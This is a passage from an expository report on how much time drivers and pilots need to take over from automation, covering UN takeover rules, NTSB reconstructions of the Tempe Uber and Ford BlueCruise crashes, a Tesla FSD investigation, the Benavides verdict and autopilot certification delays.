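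If drivers in the earlier example also need a 4-second buffer after their first input, a 7-second budget leaves them 3 seconds to make that input, and 58% would be too slow. With a 10-second budget, the share falls to about 6%. Real drivers respond faster when they see that time is short, so 58% is too pessimistic, but hurrying could also make them steer or brake badly.

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an upside-down U as the time budget grows. Outcomes are poor when the budget is shorter than the takeover time, improve as the buffer grows, and decline once the budget is longer than needed. The evidence for the first half is good, because drivers with very little time overreact and sometimes crash. The evidence for the decline is weaker. In the research they cite, safety mostly stops improving with long budgets and does not clearly get worse. The decline comes from slower,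 less comfortable handovers and from the worry that drivers who see no reason for an early request will treat it as a false alarm. Preferences also vary, and older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. The curve is a hypothesis, and Liang and colleagues call for experiments to measure it. Until that is done, a budget that is somewhat too long seems safer than one that is too short.

Liang and colleagues favour *adaptive time budgets*, which vary with the driver and the situation. The car would predict how long the driver will take to resume control, add a suitable buffer and time its request to match. For example, a driver with both hands near the wheel on an empty road might get 8 seconds, and one typing on a laptop in heavy traffic might get 20. The car could base its prediction on steering and pedal sensors, the traffic it detects, and cameras that follow the driver's gaze.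 Liang and colleagues describe gaze signals as ready for use in one place but as an emerging method in another.

An adaptive time budget also requires the car to detect the problem early enough. At 130 km/h, a car covers 360 metres in 10 seconds. It can request a takeover early for a motorway exit that is on its map, but when a sensor fails or a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, the available time depends on the road, not the driver. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors and warnings between cars, and expect little from new designs of takeover request.

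### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the first international regulation for Level 3 cars, sets numerical requirements for returning control to the driver. It has been in force since January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

Before an event that the car can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, it must request a takeover early enough to stop by itself if the driver never responds. When something unexpected happens or a component fails, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins what the regulation calls a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. It switches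 on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its lane and without braking harder than about 4 metres per second squared.

The fallback may not start until at least 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it may start immediately. A car that holds 130 km/h for those 10 seconds covers 360 metres, and it needs about another 160 metres to stop at the permitted braking rate. For a planned event, the car must therefore issue the request at least 520 metres before the point it cannot pass.

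Under the regulation, taking hold of the wheel after a request to take over is not enough to switch the system off. The system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

The 10 seconds set the earliest moment for the fallback, but they don't guarantee the driver that much time in an unexpected event, because an obstacle may be much closer. The system therefore has to keep handling emergencies during the handover, by braking hard or steering within its lane if a collision is imminent. This seems the right way to divide the work, because a person who has just looked up from a film does not have to react within a second or two. However, if the driver is asleep or slow to respond, the car may stop in a motorway lane.

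### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted broader rules for automated driving. They cover driverless vehicles and cars that rely on a *fallback user*, a person who must take over on request. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page of excerpts from the forum's records, lists votes in favour from the European Union and eleven countries, including the United States, China and Japan. Under the general standard, automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

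According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. SAE International's definition of Level 3 does not require as much.

GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal for draft guidance on where the user must be looking before taking over. The relevant area includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and looking at only one of these may be enough, depending on the situation. That is a low bar, since someone who has glanced at the instruments may not have seen a lorry alongside. Under another draft proposal, the car would continuously show the information a user needs to take over, for example through ambient lighting or a change of dashboard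 colour.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the automatic fallback is expected to end with the vehicle completely stopped and its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. SAE International proposes adding that a vehicle leaving its operating limits must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it has a fallback user (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

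The new rules depend less on fixed thresholds than Regulation 157 does. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), they rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than on a single performance figure. This leaves room for adaptive time budgets, but the safety case then depends heavily on how well the manufacturer has tested drivers who respond slowly. The draft guidance calls for test participants who reflect the people likely to use the car, not only engineers, and encourages manufacturers to justify how many they tested. If the lognormal example is roughly right, a few dozen participants would not be enough.

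The working group left the transition from automated driving to driver assistance for later work. This gap matters for drivers who take over successfully, because a driver who accepts control from a Level 3 system may find that the car is still steering, but at Level 2, where the driver must watch the road.

The rules do not yet protect anyone automatically, and they exist in two versions. One is a global technical regulation, and each country must adopt it into its own law or give notice that it cannot, according to the US road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The other is UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object to it, although UN News expected the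 rules to take effect in about a month.

### The Tempe crash: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

All of these rules assume that the system detects the problem in time to request help. An Uber test vehicle failed to do this in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

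| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 71 km/h | Looks down towards the centre console, where her phone is |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor detects her; system classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
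| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not on a collision course | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; system holds back any braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Takes the steering wheel |
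| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before it. Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians walking across the road away from a crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path, so its predictions repeatedly missed that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. Because the system was prone to false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay to give it time to check the hazard or the operator time to act. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

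The alert gave the operator 0.2 seconds to respond before the impact. Even the shortest average time to resume control in the research that Zhang and colleagues collected was more than three times as long. The operator also looked up too late to stop the car. At 71 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum Uber's system allowed, needs about 28 metres to stop, so the brakes would have had to be on 1.4 seconds before the impact.

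The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the probable cause as the operator's distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television programme. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months before the crash.

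An earlier alert might have helped even a distracted operator. If the system had sounded it at the first detection, she would have had about 4.2 seconds to respond before the last moment to brake. In the lognormal example, three in four drivers respond within that time. But at first the system had detected only an object that it classified as a vehicle in another lane, and alerts for every such object would sound almost constantly in traffic.

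## Driver assistance that fails without warning

A car with partial automation can drive into an obstacle without warning if its sensors miss it. Many cars have two safeguards in case the driver misses it too. A *driver monitoring system* uses a camera or sensor to judge whether the driver is paying attention to the road, and warns them if not. *Automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted enough.

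In early 2024, the driver and both safeguards failed in two fatal crashes in the United States. Each time, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at motorway speed, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered beforehand. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes. It has unusually good evidence of the drivers' attention because the cars recorded where they were looking in the last five seconds before impact.

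### How driver monitoring works

The older way to monitor drivers is to measure the force on the steering wheel. A driver holding the wheel turns it slightly from time to time, so the car displays a warning if the sensor registers no force for a while. The test is crude because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. How well it works also depends on how strictly the carmaker applies it. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car's Level 2 system was on for 37 minutes, but the sensor registered force from the driver for only 25 seconds.

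A camera gives more direct evidence. In the 2022 Mach-E, it sits on top of the steering column, and software estimates the direction of the driver's eyes and head and assigns each gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument display, the centre screen, a side window or the footwell. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. When the driver looks away from it, a timer starts, and the car responds in stages.

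| Driver's behaviour | Car's response |
|---|---|
| Looks away for 5 seconds | Shows a visual warning, with a chime unless the driver is looking at the instrument display |
| Looks at the instrument display for 3 more seconds | Adds the chime |
| Still does not look back | Sounds a continuous alert and adds a vibration |
| Does not respond at all | Brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane lines |

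The last stage is an automatic fallback. It should work well for a driver who has slumped over with their head down, since nothing would interrupt the sequence. But the camera system is not designed to recognise drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsy drivers from changes in their steering, and it only works when the driver is steering.

The bigger weakness is that a 0.2-second look at the windscreen usually resets the timer to zero. A driver could therefore look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole journey. Their eyes would be off the road 96% of the time, and the car would never issue an alert.

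### San Antonio: three glances at the road

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. BlueCruise was steering the car at 120 km/h (74.7 mph), slightly above the limit. The car hit a Honda CR-V that was standing in the same lane, and the CR-V's driver died. The NTSB could not establish why the CR-V had stopped, but its driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas standard for drunk driving.

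An attentive driver could have seen the Honda. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 400 metres, which the Ford took 12 seconds to cover. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead of the Ford had come upon the Honda in the same lane and steered around it.

The Ford's monitoring system sounded alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds. The table shows where he looked in the last 5 seconds before the crash. The distances are based on the car's speed, which hardly changed.

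| Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance from the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for a total of 1 second. (One passage in the NTSB report gives 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists add up to 1 second.) Each glance reset the timer, and throughout these 5 seconds the software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

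His first glance, at 120 metres, was his last good chance to stop. A car at this speed needs about 57 metres to stop under hard braking, so he had 1.9 seconds to recognise the danger and start braking. By the second glance, he could no longer have stopped in time, but braking could still have reduced the force of the impact.

It is hard to tell from a 0.4-second glance that a car ahead is stationary. At night on an open road, the main clue is that its image grows. The Honda's image grew by only about an eighth during the first glance. It grew by a third during the second, which is much easier to notice, but by then it was too late. People are also worse at spotting hazards they don't expect. In laboratory research that the NTSB cites, people could spot a hazard in less than half a second of traffic video when half the clips contained one. When only 1% did, they missed 57% of the hazards.

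Drivers also respond more slowly after a long look away from the road. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Those who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond, and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed.

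The driver later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." According to Ford's notes of a conversation with him, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may well have believed it, since he had kept looking up. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, so he knew the system, and better instructions would probably not have helped much.

The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to complacency and overreliance on the automation. Besides the missed hazard, it had recordings that showed where he looked and that he had received two alerts.

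### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman using BlueCruise hit a Hyundai Elantra at 116 km/h in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help its driver. Both men died, one while standing beside the Elantra and the other while getting out of it.

The Ford's driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. Another test found traces of cannabis. She was also driving 43 km/h above the 72 km/h roadworks limit.

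The road curved, and drivers had a clear view of the Elantra from about 160 metres away. At her speed, a driver had about 3.4 seconds to notice it and start braking hard in time to stop, compared with 6.9 seconds at the speed limit. She may have had less time than that, because another car ahead of her swerved around the Elantra at the last moment and may have hidden it until then. Investigators could not determine whether it did, because the Ford's record of the traffic ahead starts only 2 seconds before the crash.

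BlueCruise made it easy to drive this fast. Ford offered a speed assistant that reads speed-limit signs, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to exceed the limit by up to 32 km/h. The Ford was going faster than that setting allowed, so the assistant was almost certainly off. Roadworks did not prevent hands-free driving either, as long as the lanes were wide enough.

The monitoring system issued an alert 26 seconds before the crash. For the last 5 seconds, it recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. The camera's photograph from 2 seconds before the impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open and her left hand around a dark object with a straight edge.

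Investigators suspected that the object was a phone, and tested whether she could have been looking at it. They put a driver of similar height in another Mach-E, matched his position to the photograph and gave him a phone to hold at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen, whether he held it upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, the system correctly recorded that his eyes were off the road. The camera points at the driver's face, so it could not detect an object blocking the view ahead.

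The test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but does not prove that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the time, and nobody examined the phone for other activity. Alcohol alone could explain why someone facing the road did not react to a stopped car. The camera measured the direction of her gaze, which is weak evidence of whether she was paying attention to the road.

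### Why the automatic brakes did not act

Emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not activate in either. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 metres. The software rated its confidence in this detection at 0 out of 5, and emergency braking required a 5. A collision warning, which requires less confidence, followed in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if it reached the driver.

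The Mach-E combines a camera with radar. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but to radar a stationary car can look much like a sign, a bridge support or an overpass. If the Mach-E braked hard for every stationary echo, it would cause crashes behind it. Ford therefore designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 105 km/h (65 mph), and set a high threshold for emergency braking. In signal detection terms, Ford faced the same choice as a human observer and set a strict criterion, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

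Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect emergency braking based on this generation of camera and radar to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and high speed. It added that its way of weighing false alarms was consistent with the industry's. This is a fair account of the engineering, but Ford did not fully share it with drivers. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention that it does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 105 km/h.

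The driver and the automatic brakes are also more likely to fail in the same situation. On a fast road with little traffic, a stationary car is what a driver least expects and what the sensors are worst at classifying. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would therefore badly underestimate the chance of both failing together.

None of the main tests used such speeds, so they could not have revealed this problem. When Ford built these cars, the US government's rating programme tested emergency braking for a stationary car at up to 40 km/h, and Europe's tested it at up to 80 km/h. The Mach-E did well in both.

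A new US standard, FMVSS 127, goes further by requiring most new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 100 km/h, including at night. Between 100 and 145 km/h, the brakes must activate, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car. The NTSB calculated that in the San Antonio crash, braking from 44 metres before the Honda, the distance a car needs to stop from 100 km/h, would have reduced the impact speed from about 119 to 63 km/h. According to crash research the NTSB cites, that would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

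Several studies have found that emergency braking and collision warnings reduce crashes. There is less evidence that automated steering reduces them further. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash avoidance features. The cars with partial automation did not crash less often. The models dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better, but carmakers cannot assume that partial automation prevents enough crashes to make up for those it fails to prevent.

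### Stricter monitoring

Several organisations have tried to define what a driver monitoring system should detect. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets the most specific limits for manufacturers seeking its top rating. The table compares its October 2025 protocol with the Fords in the two crashes, using the NTSB's figures.

| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
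| Single long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Does not add them up | Detects a total of 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held on the upper part of the steering wheel | Does not detect it | Must detect it |

With a 3-second limit, the second alert in San Antonio would have come at least 2 seconds earlier, when the Honda was still more than 300 metres away. The rule on repeated looks might have triggered another alert, because the recordings show that the Ford's driver looked away for at least 10 of the last 30 seconds, and Euro NCAP's limit is 10. (The NTSB estimates 14 to 20 seconds, but this includes a look away that mostly came before those 30 seconds began.) It is less certain that another alert would have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's driver had already responded to two alerts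 by looking up briefly and then back at the screen.

IIHS also tests how easily a driver can cheat. Its testers check how accurately the car tracks the eyes and head, hold a rectangular object in place of a phone, and hang a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. In its first round of ratings, in 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor and none good. The NTSB said BlueCruise compared favourably with other manufacturers' systems, so a buyer who consulted the ratings would have had little reason to suspect that a 0.2-second glance could reset the timer.

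Ratings are voluntary, but UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets minimum requirements for partial automation in the countries that apply it. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if they are not, and stop itself if they remain unresponsive. The regulation also forbids manufacturers to describe a system in ways that mislead customers about what it can do. The United States does not apply this regulation and has no performance standard of its own for driver monitoring. The European Union also requires distraction warnings in all new cars from July 2026, whether or not they have partial automation.

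The NTSB cannot issue regulations, but it recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. It said the systems should add up the time drivers spend on short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and repeat alerts often enough to keep glances short. It asked Ford to make the same changes, to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.

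It also asked NHTSA to make carmakers collect better data, because a manufacturer can't correct a fault it doesn't know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. US rules require carmakers to report serious crashes involving partial automation, but not to equip their cars to detect and transmit them. Tesla's cars transmit such data, and Tesla accounts for about 85% of all reported incidents. Much of that share is probably due to better detection, so the totals can't be used to determine whose system is safest.

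### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In the BlueCruise crashes, the software did not detect that anything was wrong. A car may, however, be able to detect problems with its own sensors. If low sun is blinding a camera, the software can in principle detect that the image is poor and warn the driver before it misses anything.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does this reliably. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system. It relies entirely on cameras because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. At the same time, Tesla introduced software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated.

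NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crash reports, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) finds that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

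Drivers can see low sun or dust in the air, but they cannot directly tell how well the cameras are working. FSD may also have driven them safely through similar glare many times before. If the alert comes just before the crash, they have almost no time to respond unless they have already noticed the danger.

Tesla started work on improved detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has also announced a new way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the effect of glare. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had the improved detection software or when they had received it. NHTSA also warned that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to an undercount of crashes.

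The preliminary investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a story by the US site Electrek. The news item describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla how long its system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching off. These figures would show how much time a driver has. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and what it gave up in return. Ford faced the same trade-off with stationary cars.

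In 2024, Tesla also changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the letter asks why. Removing the chime could matter a great deal, because drivers respond more slowly to purely visual alerts, and a driver looking out of a side window may not see the message at all. But if the old alert sounded too often, drivers may have learned to ignore it. The letter also requests Tesla's test data, which could help to show which risk was greater.

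Other questions concern what Tesla has led drivers to expect. The letter lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Elon Musk replied to a user who asked about texting while using FSD, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Another accompanied a video of a driver making espresso behind the wheel. Tesla's website does state, in smaller print at the bottom of the page, that the driver must supervise.

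Such messages may affect how drivers use their cars. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things other than driving. The survey cannot separate the influence of advertising from that of the cars' performance.

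Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. The letter lists questions and describes an alleged defect, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective.

### Who is responsible: Benavides v. Tesla

Ford's manual tells BlueCruise users that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times, and other carmakers take the same position. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to decide whether a carmaker can still be liable for a crash when the driver has this responsibility.

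On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an earlier Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to it, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and Tesla said that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs accepted that McGee was at fault but argued that Tesla was too, because it had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

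On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Later that month, Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and said it would appeal.

Dividing the responsibility between Tesla and the driver seems more reasonable than placing all of it on the driver, though the exact percentages are a matter of judgement. Decades of research on monitoring show that inattention during partial automation is predictable, and a company that knows how its customers will behave can be expected to design for it. Tesla's strongest point is that a manufacturer cannot supervise every driver, and a rule that made it pay for any misuse could discourage useful safety features.

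The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but it too found that both the drivers and the technology played a part in the BlueCruise crashes. It named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. The contributing factors it listed included the car's inability to detect the Honda in San Antonio and Ford's poor integration of speed control in Philadelphia. In an NTSB news release (2026), chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said that manufacturers and federal regulators must ensure that the technology keeps all road users safe.

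McGee's foot on the accelerator also shows that an intervention can itself be the error. Drivers need to be able to override the car's braking because it sometimes brakes for no reason. But McGee was looking for his phone, and the car treated the pressed pedal as a deliberate override. A monitoring camera could help distinguish deliberate overrides from accidental ones. The system in the 2022 Mach-E already has a gaze zone for the footwell, so a car could in principle sound an alarm, or prevent the pedal from overriding the brakes, when the driver presses the accelerator while looking at the floor.

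## How long pilots take to recognise and correct autopilot faults

Like the driver of a Level 2 car, a pilot monitoring an autopilot must catch unannounced faults, but the pilot usually has more time and space to do so. An airliner also has a second pilot who can notice what the first one misses. Before approving an autopilot, regulators require tests showing that the aircraft stays safe even if the pilot does nothing for a few seconds after recognising a fault. These tests provide much less information about how long pilots take to recognise the fault.

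### How a fault shows itself

*Automatic Pilot System Approval*, a 1968 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists three ways a pilot first learns of an autopilot fault: the aircraft leaves its intended path, the controls move abnormally, or a reliable warning system reports the fault.

Pilots recognise sudden autopilot faults much sooner than gradual ones. In a *hardover*, the autopilot drives a control surface, such as an aileron (the hinged panel that rolls the aircraft), as far as it will go, and the pilot feels the aircraft lurch. In a *slowover*, the aircraft drifts so gently that the pilot can notice it only from the instruments. The FAA's current circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), accepts that a sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant period unless the aircraft has an alarm for steep banking.

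Pilots usually have more time to correct a fault when the aircraft is higher. An aircraft falling at 10,000 feet a minute from 35,000 feet takes three and a half minutes to reach the ground. An airliner approaching a runway at 140 knots on the usual 3-degree slope descends about 12 feet a second, so at 500 feet (150 metres) it is 40 seconds from the ground. A fault that steepens the descent to 6 degrees cuts this to 20 seconds, and the pilot needs some of the remaining height to pull out. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers for a separate safety assessment if the autopilot will be used below 500 feet.

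Flying higher does not give the pilot more time to correct a fault that overturns or overstresses the aircraft. A small aircraft rolling at 15 degrees a second reaches a 60-degree bank in 4 seconds, whether it is at 1,000 feet or 20,000.

### The three-second delay

To test an autopilot, engineers inject a fault during a flight or simulator session. The test pilot recognises the fault, waits for a fixed time and then recovers by switching the autopilot off or overpowering it. The wait represents an ordinary pilot's reaction time. Under the 1968 circular, the test pilot on an approach may know the purpose of the flight, but nobody may announce when the fault will occur.

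The aircraft must stay within set limits throughout. The older European guidance, *Automatic-pilot System*, limits bank to 60 degrees en route and 30 degrees on final approach. The aircraft must not stall, and the forces on it must stay between 0 and 2 g, where 1 g is normal gravity.

The FAA's delays have hardly changed since 1968.

| Phase of flight | Delay in 1968 | Delay since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
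| Climb, cruise and descent | 3 s | 3 s |
| Turns and other manoeuvres | 1 s | 1 s |
| Approach | 1 s | 1 s |
| Last part of the approach or landing | None, if the pilot can see out | None, for example below 80 feet |

The 1968 circular changed when the three-second period begins. In earlier tests, it began when an accelerometer or other instrument registered the aircraft's response. Pilots in normal service have no such instrument, so the FAA moved the start to when the pilot recognises the fault.

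Under the current circular, the recognition point for a hardover is when a pilot with no outside view could be expected to see the need to act. Movement of the control column or wheel is not enough by itself. Recognition should normally take at least 1 second, and manufacturers must justify assuming less. The pilot therefore starts to recover from a hardover about 4 seconds after the fault in cruise and 2 seconds after it on approach. For a slowover, timing starts only when the deviation reaches an agreed size on the instruments, which may be much later.

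The rule for small aircraft was vaguer. It limited what a hardover could do to the aircraft "within a reasonable period of time", according to *Automation in General Aviation*, a 1997 report by the FAA researchers Beringer and Harris. In guidance from 1991, the FAA interpreted this as three seconds after the pilot first detects the roll. The phrase itself does not specify how many seconds are reasonable, how alert the pilot is, or whether the time before detection counts. Test staff told Beringer and Harris that they had missed some faults until someone pointed them out, sometimes after the aircraft had passed the limits. Those autopilots failed certification, so the method does catch some faults that are too subtle.

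The source of the three-second figure is unclear. Cooling and Herbers, writing about autopilot lawsuits in 1983, found no studies to support either delay. One suggestion is that the figures come from a study of airline pilots at an Air Force base in the 1960s. The international panel that reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX also identified no supporting studies, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body.

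In 1968, the FAA justified the delays on the grounds that operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. This is a weak basis for setting the length of the delays, given how people perform on long watches. The FAA still listed the 2014 circular among its current guidance in September 2025, in *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*.

### Eight autopilot faults in a simulator

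Beringer and Harris measured how long private and commercial pilots take to recognise and correct autopilot faults. They ran two studies in a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a single-engine aircraft that one person can fly. The first study had 29 pilots and the second had 24, some of whom had taken part in the first. All were qualified to fly on instruments and had used autopilots before.

The pilots thought the study was about routine autopilot use. After half an hour of practice, each flew a route lasting a little over an hour with the autopilot on as much as possible, while talking to air traffic control and looking out for other aircraft. Four faults occurred during each flight, 13 to 15 minutes apart in the first study. The table shows six of the eight faults.

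| Fault | Action timed | Median | Mean | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aileron driven to its limit, roll of 12–15° a second | Disconnecting the autopilot | 3.1 s | 7.3 s | 43 s |
| Autopilot commands a roll of 6° a second | Disconnecting the autopilot | 8.5 s | 16.5 s | 107 s |
| Nose drifts down by 0.2° a second | Disconnecting the autopilot | 15.4 s | 24.8 s | 74 s |
| Attitude indicator slowly fails and the autopilot follows it | First diagnosis | 35 s | 49 s | 263 s |
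| Trim motor runs away, nose up | Pulling the circuit breaker | 23.5 s | 35.4 s | 110 s |
| Trim motor runs away, nose down | Pulling the circuit breaker | 16.1 s | 36.4 s | 160 s |

Only the most violent fault had a median response time within the 4 seconds testers allow for an obvious fault. About a fifth of the pilots still took 5 seconds or more to disconnect the autopilot after that fault. Most pilots turned the control wheel against the roll before or while they disconnected, which kept the average maximum bank to 38 degrees. The gentler failure of the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, led to a steeper average of 48 degrees because pilots took longer to notice it.

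Many of the delays occurred because pilots chose to leave the autopilot on, not because they were slow to notice the fault. When the autopilot commanded a roll, ten of the 29 pilots left it on and overpowered it by hand, and they took about 20 seconds longer to disconnect it than those who did so immediately. Beringer and Harris suggest that some pilots keep a faulty autopilot running to see what it does, because a good description of the fault makes the repair cheaper. During the slow pitch fault in the first study, three pilots never worked out what was wrong and flew against the autopilot.

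This is dangerous when the fault involves the *trim*, a small adjustable surface on the tail that holds the nose at a chosen angle so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling. If the trim motor runs when it should not, the autopilot at first holds the nose steady against it, which hides the fault just as Bainbridge's controller hides a leaking pipe. When the pilot disconnects the autopilot, the pilot has to hold the full force, and the motor may still be running. Holding down the disconnect button stops the motor temporarily, but only pulling the trim circuit breaker ends the problem. In the first study, only three pilots did both in the right order.

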